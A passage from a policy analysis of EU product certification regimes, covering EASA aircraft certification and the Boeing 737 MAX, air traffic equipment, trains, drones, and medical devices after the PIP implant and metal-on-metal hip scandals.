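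The same company then designs a function that automatically pushes the aircraft's nose down when it comes close to a stall. The function is novel, and it is complex because it depends on sensors, software and the pilots' reactions. Despite the company's good record, the likelihood of a hidden failure is now medium. EASA (2024) treats changes to an aircraft's handling, including its flight-control functions, as critical. The function therefore falls in class 3, and EASA's own test crew would fly an agreed selection of the tests. If the company had only a medium record, the function would fall in class 4 and the crew would fly a large number of the tests.

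The outcome depends on how the company describes the function. If the company persuades EASA that the function is only a small extension of an existing system, it still counts as complex but no longer as novel, and it drops to class 2. If EASA also accepts that a failure would not be critical, the function drops to class 1 and nobody at EASA verifies it. Two rules reduce this danger. An item counts as critical if its effect on handling is uncertain, and the company must report later developments that could raise the risk. But EASA still learns most of what it knows about a new function from the company that designed it.

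### The Boeing 737 MAX

The United States certified the Boeing 737 MAX under different rules, but similar misjudgements had fatal results. Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added a software function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, wrong readings from one sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly. The pilots lost control, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

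The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can authorise a manufacturer's employees to examine designs and determine on its behalf whether they comply with the rules. About 1,500 people at Boeing belonged to the unit that did this, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw it. The FAA delegated most of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing, eventually including the safety assessment of the system that contained MCAS.

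MCAS also became much more powerful during the project. The original design acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when two different kinds of measurement indicated a need for it, and could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and stopped requiring the second kind of measurement, so one faulty sensor could now set it off. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this extension, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not.

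In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted activation. The transport committee of the US House of Representatives found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. The committee also published Boeing minutes from 2013 in which employees warned that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to extra certification work and pilot training. Boeing had a strong reason to avoid such training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

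The official inquiries blamed both Boeing and the FAA. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, including EASA, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. The House committee criticised Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight". It also cited a 2016 survey in which 39% of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

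An authority that checks only a sample will always struggle to catch a company that hides what it knows, but Boeing's deception only partly explains the failure. Some FAA staff knew about the more powerful version of MCAS, and the information did not reach the colleagues who needed it. The FAA had also delegated the safety assessment to Boeing, where an independent engineer might have questioned the reliance on one sensor.

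EASA did not catch the problem either. EASA's *Aircraft certification* describes how the EU and the United States validate each other's type certificates under an agreement. The validating side concentrates on selected points instead of repeating the whole examination. EASA approved the MAX in March 2017, within weeks of the FAA, relying on the FAA's work, which had in turn relied on Boeing's. EASA did not do its own detailed safety assessment of MCAS.

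After the first crash, the FAA issued a directive reminding pilots how to stop unwanted movements of the tail. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. EASA grounded the MAX in Europe on 12 March 2019, two days after the second crash and a day before the FAA grounded it.

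### What changed after the crashes

In April 2019 EASA set four conditions for letting the Boeing 737 MAX fly again. EASA would approve the design changes itself rather than leave this to the FAA, and would carry out a broader independent review of the design. Investigators also had to understand the two accidents well enough, and pilots had to receive adequate training. EASA reviewed the rest of the flight controls as well as MCAS, and its pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020.

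In Boeing's new design, MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it. The FAA lifted its grounding in November 2020. EASA waited until January 2021 and added its own requirements. It also allowed crews to switch off a stall warning triggered by a faulty sensor, because the constant shaking of the control column could distract them.

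EASA's director at the time, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that the agency would carry out more of its own safety assessments when it validated American designs. These assessments reduce the chance that EASA and the FAA will both miss the same fault, but they mean more work for EASA and longer waits for manufacturers. EASA still validates American certificates instead of examining every design from the beginning, so it has to decide which parts of the FAA's work to trust.

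The US Congress tightened the rules on delegation in December 2020. The FAA must now review the manufacturer's assumptions about critical design features before delegating work on them, and it has more control over which company employees may act on its behalf. Congress kept delegation because the FAA would otherwise need far more specialist engineers.

A European company signs its own declaration and EASA decides how much of the supporting evidence to verify, whereas the FAA uses company employees to make findings in its name. This legal difference makes responsibility clearer in the European system, but it offers little protection where EASA chooses not to check the evidence. For a class 1 item, the only independent check during certification may come from another employee of the same company.

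EASA can certify an airliner without reading large parts of the evidence, whereas EMA's assessors examine the results of every relevant human trial. However, EASA's experts can get involved while the company is still developing the aircraft, when a dangerous feature is easier to change. They can do so only if the company tells them about the feature and they recognise that it deserves their attention.

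## Air traffic equipment, trains and drones: sectors that changed regime

EASA began certifying airliner designs in 2003, but for the next twenty years EU law did not require its certificate for the radios and computers that air traffic controllers use. Manufacturers and air traffic control organisations themselves declared that this equipment complied with the rules. In 2023 the EU decided that EASA should certify the most critical of it. Lawmakers have also changed the regime for trains and drones. An EU agency now authorises trains intended for use in several countries, and small drones carry CE marks even though they are aircraft.

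### Air traffic equipment under the 2004 rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 552/2004* (2004) applied the New Approach to air traffic control. Air navigation service providers, the organisations that run air traffic control, had bought equipment to national specifications, so manufacturers had to adapt their products for each country. Lawmakers responded with common essential requirements and voluntary European specifications. As with the pillar drill, equipment that followed the specifications was presumed to conform to those requirements.

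The procedure involved two declarations. The maker of a component, such as a radio, declared that the component met the requirements or was suitable for its use. The provider then verified the complete system, signed a second declaration and sent it with a technical file to the national supervisory authority before putting the system into service. The authority could ask for more information and restrict or ban equipment that did not comply. The regulation did not require the provider to wait for the authority's approval, although the authority might also have to assess the system on other grounds, such as safety. Notified bodies took part only where more detailed rules gave them a task.

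Air traffic components needed no CE mark under this regulation. The European Parliament and Council considered the mark excessive for a small market with hardly any buyers outside air traffic control. The law also gave the buyer, the air traffic service provider, a much larger role than the buyer of a drill has, because the provider had to check the finished system and take responsibility for it.

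Lawmakers adopted these rules less than two years after one of Europe's worst air traffic control disasters. In July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people, while the Swiss control centre responsible for them was running its radar system in a reduced mode for maintenance. The EU did not respond by requiring certificates for control equipment. Certificates would probably not have prevented the collision, since investigators focused mainly on the centre's staffing and management and on conflicting instructions to the pilots.

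### Why EASA proposed certification

In 2018 lawmakers repealed the 2004 regulation, though parts of it stayed in force until September 2023. They let the Commission decide which equipment would need a certificate and which would need only a declaration, and EASA prepared the proposal.

EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2022-09* (2022) describes the need for the new rules as "not directly driven by safety events" and adds that the lack of common technical specifications had rarely caused safety problems. EASA's main complaint, which lawmakers had made in nearly the same words in 2004, was that national specifications dominated purchasing and manufacturers had to adapt their products to each market. After eighteen years, declarations based on voluntary specifications had still not produced a common market.

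EASA also objected to how the old rules divided responsibility. Those rules placed most of the work on providers and regulated manufacturers only indirectly, so some design and production work received little or no public oversight. Manufacturers also faced too many checks, because each provider that bought a product examined its maker, and so did that provider's national authority. A company selling one flight data system in ten countries could have to satisfy ten customers and ten authorities, none of which had clear responsibility for the design as a whole.

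The safety argument was about future risks. Control centres will rely more on automation and on systems that share data across borders, so a fault or incompatibility in one centre could affect others. EASA feared that without common rules, providers might introduce technology before it was ready.

On a scale from –10 to +10, EASA gave its proposal for certification and related declarations +4 for safety, which it called a low benefit, and +6 for economic effects. Based on interviews and surveys with some providers and manufacturers, it estimated that fewer audits would save 10–15% of the cost of acquiring equipment. Manufacturers would first have to pay for approvals and certificates, but EASA expected the savings to outweigh these costs over time.

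These scores rest on a weak comparison, because the only alternative EASA scored was letting the old declarations lapse in 2023 and putting nothing in their place. It did not score a stronger version of the old system, with binding specifications and declarations that every country had to accept. Its assessment therefore supports common rules, but offers little evidence that certification works better than a well-designed declaration.

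The public consultation drew 1,160 comments, according to EASA's *Opinion No 01/2023* (2023). Several commenters worried about how EASA would develop the technical specifications and who could contribute. The comments led EASA to change how it sorted equipment between procedures.

### Which equipment needs a certificate

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1768* (European Commission, 2023) sorts equipment mainly by how directly it helps controllers keep aircraft apart. Many of the examples below come from *Information Session on NPA2025-06* (Garcia-Chico, 2025), a presentation in which an EASA expert explained proposed guidance on the rules.

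| Procedure | Examples | Who vouches for the equipment | Who oversees this |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Certificate** | Controllers' radios; systems that process flight plans and radar data; collision warnings | EASA, on evidence from a manufacturer it has approved | EASA |
| **Declaration of design compliance** | Radars; instrument landing systems; data networks between ground centres | A manufacturer that EASA has approved | EASA, which reviews and registers the declaration |
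| **Statement of compliance** | Tools for sequencing arrivals; weather systems; stand-alone recorders | The provider, or an approved manufacturer at its request | The authority that oversees the provider, usually a national one |

A radar falls in the middle group even though controllers depend on it. The European Commission reasoned that radar and navigation services lack a complete view of traffic and do not themselves control the distance between aircraft. The procedure also depends on how a product is used. A radio needs a certificate if controllers use it to direct aircraft, but only a statement if a provider uses it exclusively to give pilots information. If a product combines functions from different groups, the proposed guidance applies the strictest procedure to the whole product.

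Some of these choices were debatable. In 2022 EASA named central systems for managing traffic flow as candidates for certification, but a year later the Commission put flow management in the lightest group.

Certification closely follows the procedure for aircraft, including special conditions for novel designs, and EASA chooses what to check based on risk. The declaration in the middle group is much stricter than the one for a pillar drill. EASA must first approve the company, including its ability to design the equipment. It then reviews each declaration for signs of non-compliance before registering it, and can remove it from the register if the equipment later proves unacceptably risky.

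The new rules are meant to reduce fragmentation by making EASA's specifications harder to avoid. EASA's *ATM/ANS Equipment Attestation* explains that a manufacturer seeking a certificate or making a declaration may depart from these specifications only if it demonstrates an equivalent level of safety, performance and interoperability. EASA consults the public on each request to do so. Member states must also recognise the resulting certificates and declarations without further evaluation. Providers can still order extra functions that the certificate does not cover, as long as these do not interfere with the certified ones, so some national tailoring will probably continue.

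### A slow transition

Until 12 September 2028, providers may put even the most critical new equipment into operation on their own statement of compliance. EASA must evaluate that equipment by September 2030. Equipment already in service under the old declarations counts as certified or declared unless EASA finds it does not meet the new standard.

The alternative would have been to switch off working control centres while EASA examined them. If EASA finds a defect that could harm safety, the provider must fix it immediately, but other changes can wait until the five-year transition ends.

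Manufacturers have been slow to enter the system. EASA approved the first, the Dutch radio specialist MEP, in March 2025, according to Aviacionline's *EASA grants first approval to design or production organization* (2025). R-SYS received approval number 008 in May 2026, according to ATC Network's *R-SYS Becomes the First Slovak Company to Obtain EASA DPO Certification*. If EASA numbers its approvals in order, it had approved about eight companies in fourteen months. EASA's *Application for DPO* states that a company can start certifying a product while it waits for its own approval, but cannot receive the product's certificate until it is approved. A late rush of applications could therefore delay new equipment in 2028.

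### Trains: from national authorities to an EU agency

Trains already needed authorisation from national authorities, so their change of regime was not a move away from self-declaration. Under the previous law, adopted in 2008, a notified body checked a vehicle against European technical specifications, and a national safety authority then decided whether it could enter service. A locomotive built for international freight could need a separate authorisation in each country on its route, partly because each country had its own additional rules.

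When the Commission proposed a rail reform in January 2013, it counted more than 11,000 national rules. It reported that authorisation could take up to two years and cost up to €6 million in some countries. It aimed to cut both the time and the cost by 20%, and to stop national bodies from favouring established railway companies over new ones. The Commission thus justified the agency's new role on grounds of delay, cost and competition, much as EASA justified certifying air traffic equipment.

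Directive (EU) 2016/797 made the European Union Agency for Railways responsible for authorising vehicles for use in several member states. The agency began this work in eight member states in June 2019 and extended it to the rest by the end of October 2020. A company that wants to use a vehicle in only one country can apply to either the agency or the national authority.

The applicant, often the manufacturer, first decides where the vehicle will run and identifies the requirements that apply there. A notified body checks that the vehicle meets the European specifications, and another independent body checks it against the remaining national rules. The applicant signs a declaration and submits the evidence through a single online portal.

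The agency then examines whether the file is complete, relevant and consistent. It looks for gaps between the checks, such as an assessment based on a different version of the braking software from the one in the finished train, but does not normally repeat the notified body's tests. The national authorities examine whether the vehicle meets their countries' own rules. If one of them objects and cannot reach agreement with the agency, it can take the dispute to the agency's Board of Appeal.

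This procedure adds a public decision to the notified body's certificate and replaces several national decisions with one. Its weakness is that the agency relies heavily on examinations done by others, so it could miss a mistake that a notified body makes and documents consistently.

The agency has one month to tell the applicant whether the file is complete, and must normally decide within four months of receiving a complete one. For a vehicle that matches a type already authorised, it must decide within one month of the application. Most of its thousands of decisions have concerned such vehicles, which involve much less work than a new design. The four-month limit is not comparable with the two years the Commission complained of in 2013, because it leaves out the time a company spends designing tests, hiring assessors and completing its file. Meeting the limit therefore does not prove that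 the reform achieved the promised 20% cut.

The agency also checks plans for trackside equipment before the railway invites bids, if the equipment uses the European train control system, which sends signalling information directly to the driver's cab. Even a locomotive that complies with every rule is unusable abroad if it cannot process the messages from the trackside equipment there. Checking the plans at this stage is cheaper than replacing the equipment later.

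### Drones: the same aircraft under different rules

Until 2018, EU aviation law generally covered only drones heavier than 150 kg, and lighter ones fell under national rules that differed widely. When lawmakers brought all civil drones under EU law, they reasoned that market surveillance could keep some drones adequately safe without certification or EASA's involvement. Small drones, most of which had never needed a type certificate, therefore moved from national rules to the product-safety model.

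Two Commission regulations from 2019 contain the details. Regulation 2019/945 covers the product and Regulation 2019/947 covers its use. Together they create three categories, based on the risk of the flight:

- **Open:** the drone weighs less than 25 kg, stays within the pilot's sight and no more than 120 metres above the ground, and does not fly over crowds. The operator needs no authorisation for the flight.
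- **Specific:** the flight breaks one of those limits, for example because the drone goes out of sight. The operator usually has to assess the risks and obtain permission from the national aviation authority, although a declaration is enough for some standard types of flight.
- **Certified:** the drone carries passengers, for example, or is at least three metres across and flies over crowds. The drone and its operator need certificates, and the remote pilot may need a licence.

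New drones sold for the open category carry a class label from C0 to C4 next to the CE mark. C0 drones weigh less than 250 grams, and the heavier classes must stay further from people or meet stricter technical requirements. A manufacturer that follows the relevant harmonised standards can assess a C0 or C4 drone alone, but a notified body must take part in assessing C1, C2 and C3 drones.

A surveyor with a 3 kg C2 drone can photograph a roof without asking an authority, provided she has the right training and keeps the required distance from other people. To fly the same drone along 20 kilometres of power line, far out of her sight, she needs permission from the national authority, because she can no longer see a helicopter approaching or a person walking underneath.

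For flights in the specific category, the authority considers the size and speed of the drone, how many people live below its route and how likely it is to meet other aircraft. These factors determine how much evidence the operator must provide. At the higher risk levels EASA must examine the drone's design, and at the highest the drone needs a type certificate from EASA.

This method avoids the cost of certifying hobby drones to airliner standards, but it relies on operators to stay within the limits. Flying a CE-marked drone over a crowd is illegal, but neither the label nor the notified body's certificate prevents it. Certifying the drone alone would not solve this problem either, because the danger comes from how the operator uses it.

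### What the three cases have in common

Air traffic equipment and trains have to work with equipment that other organisations own. A control centre must exchange data with neighbouring centres, and a locomotive must respond correctly to signals in every country it enters. EASA and the Commission both gave this as a reason for common rules. The argument is weaker for small drones because, although they share the airspace with other aircraft, a C0 drone can fly safely in a garden without connecting to any network.

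The documents give less support to the idea that buyers could not verify what they bought. EASA complained that buyers of air traffic equipment checked manufacturers too often, not that they were unable to check them. But it expected small providers to gain the most from certified products, which suggests that some found the checks difficult. Railway companies are also professional buyers, and the Commission's case in 2013 did not depend on their being unable to check products. A person who buys a drone in a shop cannot test its software, but most people who buy a toy or a power tool cannot test those products either, and the EU requires CE marking for them rather than agency authorisation.

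Conflicting or repeated national requirements are the best-documented reason for the change in all three sectors. Manufacturers of control equipment had to satisfy several providers and authorities, train makers needed several authorisations, and drone makers faced different national rules in each country. This explains why the EU wanted one set of rules, but not why it required agency authorisation in some cases. For small drones, it solved much the same problem with CE marks that every member state must accept. It reserved EASA's certificates for drones whose failure could kill passengers or people in a crowd, and for equipment that controllers use to prevent collisions.

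## Why medical devices kept notified bodies after the implant scandals

Notified bodies still certify pacemakers, hip joints and breast implants, despite two large implant scandals around 2010. Air traffic equipment, by contrast, moved to EASA certification for reasons other than safety failures.

### Devices under the New Approach

The EU brought medical devices under the New Approach with three directives, adopted in 1990 for active implants such as pacemakers, in 1993 for most other devices and in 1998 for laboratory tests. Lawmakers wanted to harmonise national safety rules so that devices could circulate freely. The New Approach also suited a sector that ranged from sticking plasters to X-ray machines and whose products, by industry's estimate, were replaced by new versions after only about 18 months. But the European Commission's *Impact Assessment on the Revision of the Regulatory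 Framework for Medical Devices* (2012) notes that heart valves and hip implants could stay unchanged for years. Rapid change was therefore a weak argument for applying the New Approach to some of the devices that could do the most harm.

The 1993 directive sorted devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, with class III the highest. Makers of most class I products could self-declare. For a class III implant, a notified body typically audited the manufacturer's quality system, including a visit to the factory, and examined a design dossier with evidence that the implant met the essential requirements. The notified body's certificates lasted five years, and it had to inspect the manufacturer periodically. For a class IIb device, it audited the quality system but did not have to examine the design dossier. Breast implants were in class IIb until September 2003, when the Commission moved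 them to class III at the request of France and the United Kingdom.

The dossier for an implant had to include clinical data, but not necessarily from a trial of that implant. A manufacturer could rely on published studies of a similar device if it argued that the two were equivalent. A notified body could therefore certify an implant that had never been tested in a patient.

### The PIP fraud

Jean-Claude Mas founded Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) in southern France in 1991, and it became one of the world's largest makers of breast implants. PIP declared that it filled its silicone implants with an approved medical gel from the American supplier NuSil, but in most of them it used a gel it mixed itself from industrial silicone, which cost about €5 a litre instead of €35. Many accounts date the switch to 2001, but Mas told investigators that the company had been hiding its ingredients since the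 1990s.

The German certification company TÜV Rheinland first audited PIP in July 1997, certified its quality system that year, and renewed the certificate in 2002 and 2007. After breast implants moved to class III, it also examined the design dossier and certified the design in 2004. As far as the European Commission could establish, PIP's paperwork described the approved gel, so TÜV was assessing a product that PIP mostly did not make.

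According to the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. It carried out an extra audit in February 2001, after British authorities issued an alert about PIP's hydrogel implants. TÜV removed those implants from the certificate but left the silicone ones on it.

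Public authorities also inspected PIP's factory. The French agency, then called AFSSAPS, did so in June 2001 during a review of breast implants. It found several breaches and accepted in December that PIP had corrected them. The US FDA inspected PIP several times between 1996 and 2005 because of the company's saline implants, and found major deficiencies in its quality system and manufacturing. Neither the French nor the German authorities learned of the FDA's findings.

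Reports of ruptures eventually exposed PIP. French health professionals reported eight incidents to AFSSAPS in 2007, 27 in 2008 and 29 in 2009. The 2009 rate was only 0.56%, but that was unusually high for breast implants. AFSSAPS inspected the factory in March 2010 and found the unapproved silicone, along with complaints that PIP had not passed on. With those complaints included, the rupture rate rose from 3.5% in 2007 to 9.39% in 2009. A month before the inspection, PIP had told the British regulator that the rate was 0.3%. France recalled the implants on 29 March 2010.

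Better statistics might not have revealed the fraud much sooner. *Comparison of the Explantation Rate of Poly Implant Prothèse, Allergan, and Pérouse* found that, among women who had reconstructive surgery, PIP implants did not rupture significantly more often than two other brands in the first four years.

More than 400,000 women worldwide received PIP implants, according to *EU postmarket surveillance plans for medical devices*. About 30,000 of them were in France. By mid-2013 surgeons had removed the implants from almost half of the French women, and about 4,000 women had reported ruptures, according to MPO's *EU Discussion of Stricter Device Regulation Continues* (2013). Authorities struggled to find the affected women because PIP had kept no records of where its implants went and other companies had sold some under their own brands. In December 2013 a French court sentenced Mas to four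 years in prison.

### What TÜV Rheinland owed to patients

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown TÜV that the company was not using an approved gel. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the 1993 directive required of a notified body.

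The Court of Justice held in *Schmitt* (C-219/15) that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. The directive allowed it to do these things and left it some discretion about when. But if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to decide whether the certificate could stand. The Court also held that the notified body's work was meant to protect patients, but that national law would determine when a patient could claim damages.

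The duty to act on evidence gave patients limited protection because important evidence did not have to reach the notified body. EU law did not require PIP to tell TÜV about ruptures, and the FDA's findings had not even reached the German authorities that supervised TÜV.

National courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* contrasts a 2013 Toulon judgment, which held TÜV liable to French victims, with the decisions of German courts, which had rejected every claim up to that point. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017, finding no sign that TÜV had reason to be suspicious. In 2021 a French appeal court again found TÜV negligent.

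### Metal-on-metal hips

The problem with metal-on-metal hips was their design. Their makers mostly sold what they had described, unlike PIP, whose product differed from the one in its dossier. In these joints a metal ball turns in a metal socket, and surgeons hoped the metal socket would outlast a plastic-lined one in younger, active patients. The moving surfaces shed metal particles that damaged the surrounding tissue and bone, and many patients needed another operation.

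The best-known example is the ASR hip from DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary. DePuy began selling it in Europe in 2003 without first testing it in a clinical trial. By the time the company recalled it in August 2010, surgeons had implanted about 93,000. British registry data showed that 12–13% of patients needed a second operation within five years.

A surprise visit to the factory would not have prevented this, because the inspectors would have found the hip being made as the dossier described. Laboratory machines can measure how fast a joint wears, but not how a patient's tissue will react to the debris. Finding that out required a study following patients for several years, and the rules allowed a notified body to certify the hip without one.

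### The Commission's options in 2012

The Commission had started to revise the device rules before either scandal became public. Its 2008 consultation received 200 responses, 92 of them from industry and only eight from patients and consumers. A large majority of respondents opposed a bigger role for EMA. They feared that rules designed for medicines would delay new devices and raise costs, especially for the small companies that made up about 80% of the sector.

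PIP made the question more urgent. In June 2012 the European Parliament called for premarket authorisation of at least the devices in classes IIb and III. The Commission published its proposal that September, with an assessment of the main alternatives:

| Option | What would change | The Commission's view |
|---|---|---|
| **No EU action** | Nothing | Rejected, because PIP had exposed real weaknesses |
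| **National authorisation** | Each country's authority would approve devices | Rejected, because one country could refuse a device that another had approved |
| **Central authorisation** | An EU body would approve devices, as with medicines | Rejected as slow and costly, without evidence that it was needed |
| **Stricter notified bodies** | Notified bodies would face detailed criteria and inspections by an EU body or joint teams | Supported, with the choice of inspector left open |
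| **Review of every file for certain devices** | Public experts would check notified bodies' draft reports before certification | Rejected, because it could hold up several hundred devices a year |
| **Review of selected files** | Notified bodies would announce new high-risk applications, and public experts would choose perhaps 50 a year to check | Supported |

The European Commission compared fees to show the cost of central authorisation. A large drug company paid about €349,500 in EMA fees for a medicine, including scientific advice and an inspection. A notified body charged €10,000–30,000 to certify a class III device and took 10 to 15 weeks, well under EMA's 210-day limit.

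This comparison is weaker than it looks. Industry put the cost of developing a significantly new device at up to €10 million, and EMA's fees would be about 3.5% of that upper figure. An agency could also charge device makers less than drug companies. Clinical trials would probably cost much more than either fee, but lawmakers could require more trials even if notified bodies kept certifying devices.

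The Commission's better argument was that the EU lacked the staff to authorise devices centrally. The Commission had fewer than seven full-time posts for devices, while the FDA's device centre employed around 1,380 people. EMA had more than 700 staff, but critics pointed out that it had no expertise in devices. A new EU authority would have had to recruit and train assessors while manufacturers waited for decisions.

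There was also some evidence that public review could improve notified bodies' work without replacing them. Since 2004 notified bodies had been consulting national authorities before certifying devices made with animal tissue. The authorities commented on most of the roughly 130 cases. They found significant flaws at first but far fewer later, and several told the Commission that notified bodies' assessments had improved considerably. The Commission had no figures on the effect on patients.

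### Parliament's proposal for EMA approval

Dagmar Roth-Behrendt, the German Social Democrat responsible for the law in Parliament, thought the Commission's plan did too little. In April 2013 she proposed central authorisation for class III devices. A new EMA committee that included patients would oversee the procedure, according to the European Patients' Forum's *Update on the draft report on medical devices*.

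Industry campaigned against Roth-Behrendt's proposal. Eucomed's *No surprises in draft report on medical devices from Rapporteur Roth-Behrendt* (2013), a statement from the European device makers' association, warned that patients would wait longer for lifesaving devices without becoming safer. According to industry figures, devices reached Europe on average about 18 months before they reached the United States. European patients benefited from earlier access when a device worked, but they also received harmful devices sooner.

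Most national authorities opposed a larger role for EMA too. They feared that medicines specialists would dominate and device staff would become the agency's "poor relation". Several governments also had reservations about letting an EU body supervise the notified bodies in their countries.

Some doctors and organisations that pay for treatment favoured a more centralised system. The European Society of Cardiology wanted a larger role for EMA, as did Belgium's public health research centre, which thought that pooling expertise there would be simpler than fixing a fragmented system. *Draft ENVI report calls for central authorisation for high-risk medical devices* (2013) names the European Social Insurance Platform, which represents social insurers, among the supporters of central approval. Patient groups were less committed to central approval. The European Patients' Forum welcomed parts of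 Roth-Behrendt's draft but initially backed the Commission's plan for a second review of selected files.

Parliament's health committee moved away from authorising every class III device and voted for case-by-case public review. Industry was still dissatisfied, and MediWales (2013) called the new structure, with more than 600 medical experts in 21 groups, "almost Kafkaesque". On 22 October 2013, the full Parliament adopted a position under which specially qualified notified bodies would assess the riskiest devices and experts could review individual cases. Prescrire's *EU Parliament missed needed improvements in the medical devices legislation* (2013) reproduces a statement in which a group of health insurers and independent drug bulletins complained that major flaws remained.

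Negotiations with the member states lasted until 2016, and lawmakers adopted the MDR in April 2017. Notified bodies kept the power to certify even the riskiest devices. A public expert panel may now review the notified body's clinical assessment of some of these devices before certification, but the panel's opinion is not binding.

### Would an agency have caught PIP?

The Commission argued in 2012 that the PIP scandal gave no reason to introduce public authorisation, because an agency's approval would not have stopped a manufacturer from cheating afterwards. The record partly supports this. If Mas's account is right, the fraud had already begun when AFSSAPS inspected the factory in 2001 and was under way during the FDA's later inspections, but neither agency detected it.

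A South Korean case supports the same conclusion. The country's regulator approved BellaGel breast implants in late 2015, and China's regulator approved a version in 2016, according to *Current status of an implant-based augmentation mammaplasty in Korean women*. But the manufacturer, HansBiomed, had been using unapproved materials in BellaGel implants since 2009, according to *A non-manufacturer-sponsored, retrospective study to assess 2-year safety outcomes of the BellaGel®*.

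American patients largely avoided PIP's silicone implants because the FDA had restricted silicone-gel implants from all manufacturers since 1992. The manufacturers had not shown that the implants were safe. In 2000 the FDA began to require approval for saline implants as well, and PIP stopped selling those in the United States. The FDA had not discovered PIP's fraud, but a demanding authority can keep out a dishonest company by asking for evidence that the company does not have.

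An agency might also have had more freedom to confront PIP, which could have taken its business from TÜV to another notified body. TÜV could have made unannounced visits but made none. There is no proof that it held back to keep a client, and German authorities, who assessed TÜV at least once a year, found no evidence that it lacked the necessary competence. AFSSAPS uncovered the fraud because it received incident reports and could inspect the factory, and it could do both without authorising the implants. The PIP case therefore supports surprise inspections and shared incident data more than it supports public authorisation.

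The argument about fraud does not apply to metal-on-metal hips, because DePuy's dossier described the product it sold. An agency that demanded several years of patient data could have delayed the ASR hip or kept it off the market. But in 2005 the FDA cleared a version of it without a clinical trial, under a procedure for devices that are "substantially equivalent" to older ones. For the hips, the evidence the law required mattered more than whether a public or private body examined it.

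### Stricter rules for notified bodies

Before the reforms, the criteria for designating medical device notified bodies were vague. In one case, the makers of a new type of catheter complained that a notified body had examined a competitor's product too lightly. After a long investigation, the country responsible for the body withdrew its designation for those devices because the body lacked the necessary expertise.

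The Commission introduced joint assessments in 2013 without waiting for the MDR, which later made them stricter. A certifier still applies to its national authority, but experts from the Commission and other countries now inspect it together with that authority. A group of national experts makes a recommendation before the authority decides. Supervision therefore depends less on one country, which might have too few specialists or want to protect a local business.

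The MDR also requires notified bodies to use the powers that TÜV had not used. They must audit each manufacturer at least once a year, and at least once every five years they must visit unannounced and test samples. For class III devices they must test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities the company bought match the number of devices it made. The European Commission had hesitated over this last check in 2012 because it came close to an audit of the company's accounts. Schmitt had argued that PIP's purchase records would have exposed the fraud.

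To prevent another failure like the ASR hip, the MDR requires clinical investigations for most new implants and class III devices. A manufacturer can still claim equivalence to an older device in some cases, but if that device belongs to a competitor, the manufacturer needs a contract giving it full access to the device's technical documentation.

Many notified bodies dropped out under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) or took years to qualify. There were 78 notified bodies for devices in August 2011, but only about 20 had qualified under the MDR when it took effect in May 2021. Some had merged or given up, and British ones had lost their status when the United Kingdom left the EU. The number had risen to 51 by December 2025. These counts are only a rough guide to capacity, because a large notified body can handle far more work than a small one.

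That month, the European Commission concluded that the MDR had strengthened oversight of notified bodies, but that designation was still slow and notified bodies still assessed devices inconsistently. Many of those it consulted wanted more centralised governance. The Commission proposed involving its own experts and experts from other countries in the regular monitoring of notified bodies, and giving EMA a larger supporting role, but left certification with the notified bodies.

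## The device scrutiny procedure and its expert panels

In 2017, lawmakers added an expert review for some high-risk devices, but the notified body still makes the decision, and no public authority authorises the device at any point. The MDR calls this the clinical evaluation consultation procedure, and many people call it the scrutiny procedure. It covers class III implants, such as heart valves and hip joints, and powered class IIb devices that put medicines into the body or take them out, such as infusion pumps.

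### A heart valve under Article 54

Suppose a company has developed a heart valve with flaps made of a new polymer instead of animal tissue. It has tested the valve in 150 patients and followed each for a year. The company writes a clinical evaluation report, which combines the trial results, published studies of similar valves and a plan for following patients after the valve goes on sale.

The notified body checks these data and writes its own clinical evaluation assessment report. It must decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks, whether the evidence covers all the patients the valve is meant for, and whether the follow-up plan is good enough. Article 54 of the MDR then requires it to submit this report with the company's clinical documents before it can issue a certificate. Since 2022, EMA has run the secretariat that handles these files. The experts review the files but do not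 test the valve or visit the factory.

Some implants are exempt from the procedure, though the polymer valve is not. A notified body need not consult the experts when it renews an MDR certificate, or when a company modifies its own existing device without worsening its balance of benefits and risks. Guidance from the national authorities extends the second exemption to devices that companies already sold under the old directives, so many familiar implants are exempt. A third exemption applies if the Commission has adopted common specifications for the clinical evaluation of that kind of device and the manufacturer has followed them.

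Screening experts first decide whether the valve needs an opinion. The MDR gives them three criteria:

- the device, or the procedure for using it, is novel and could have a major clinical or health impact;
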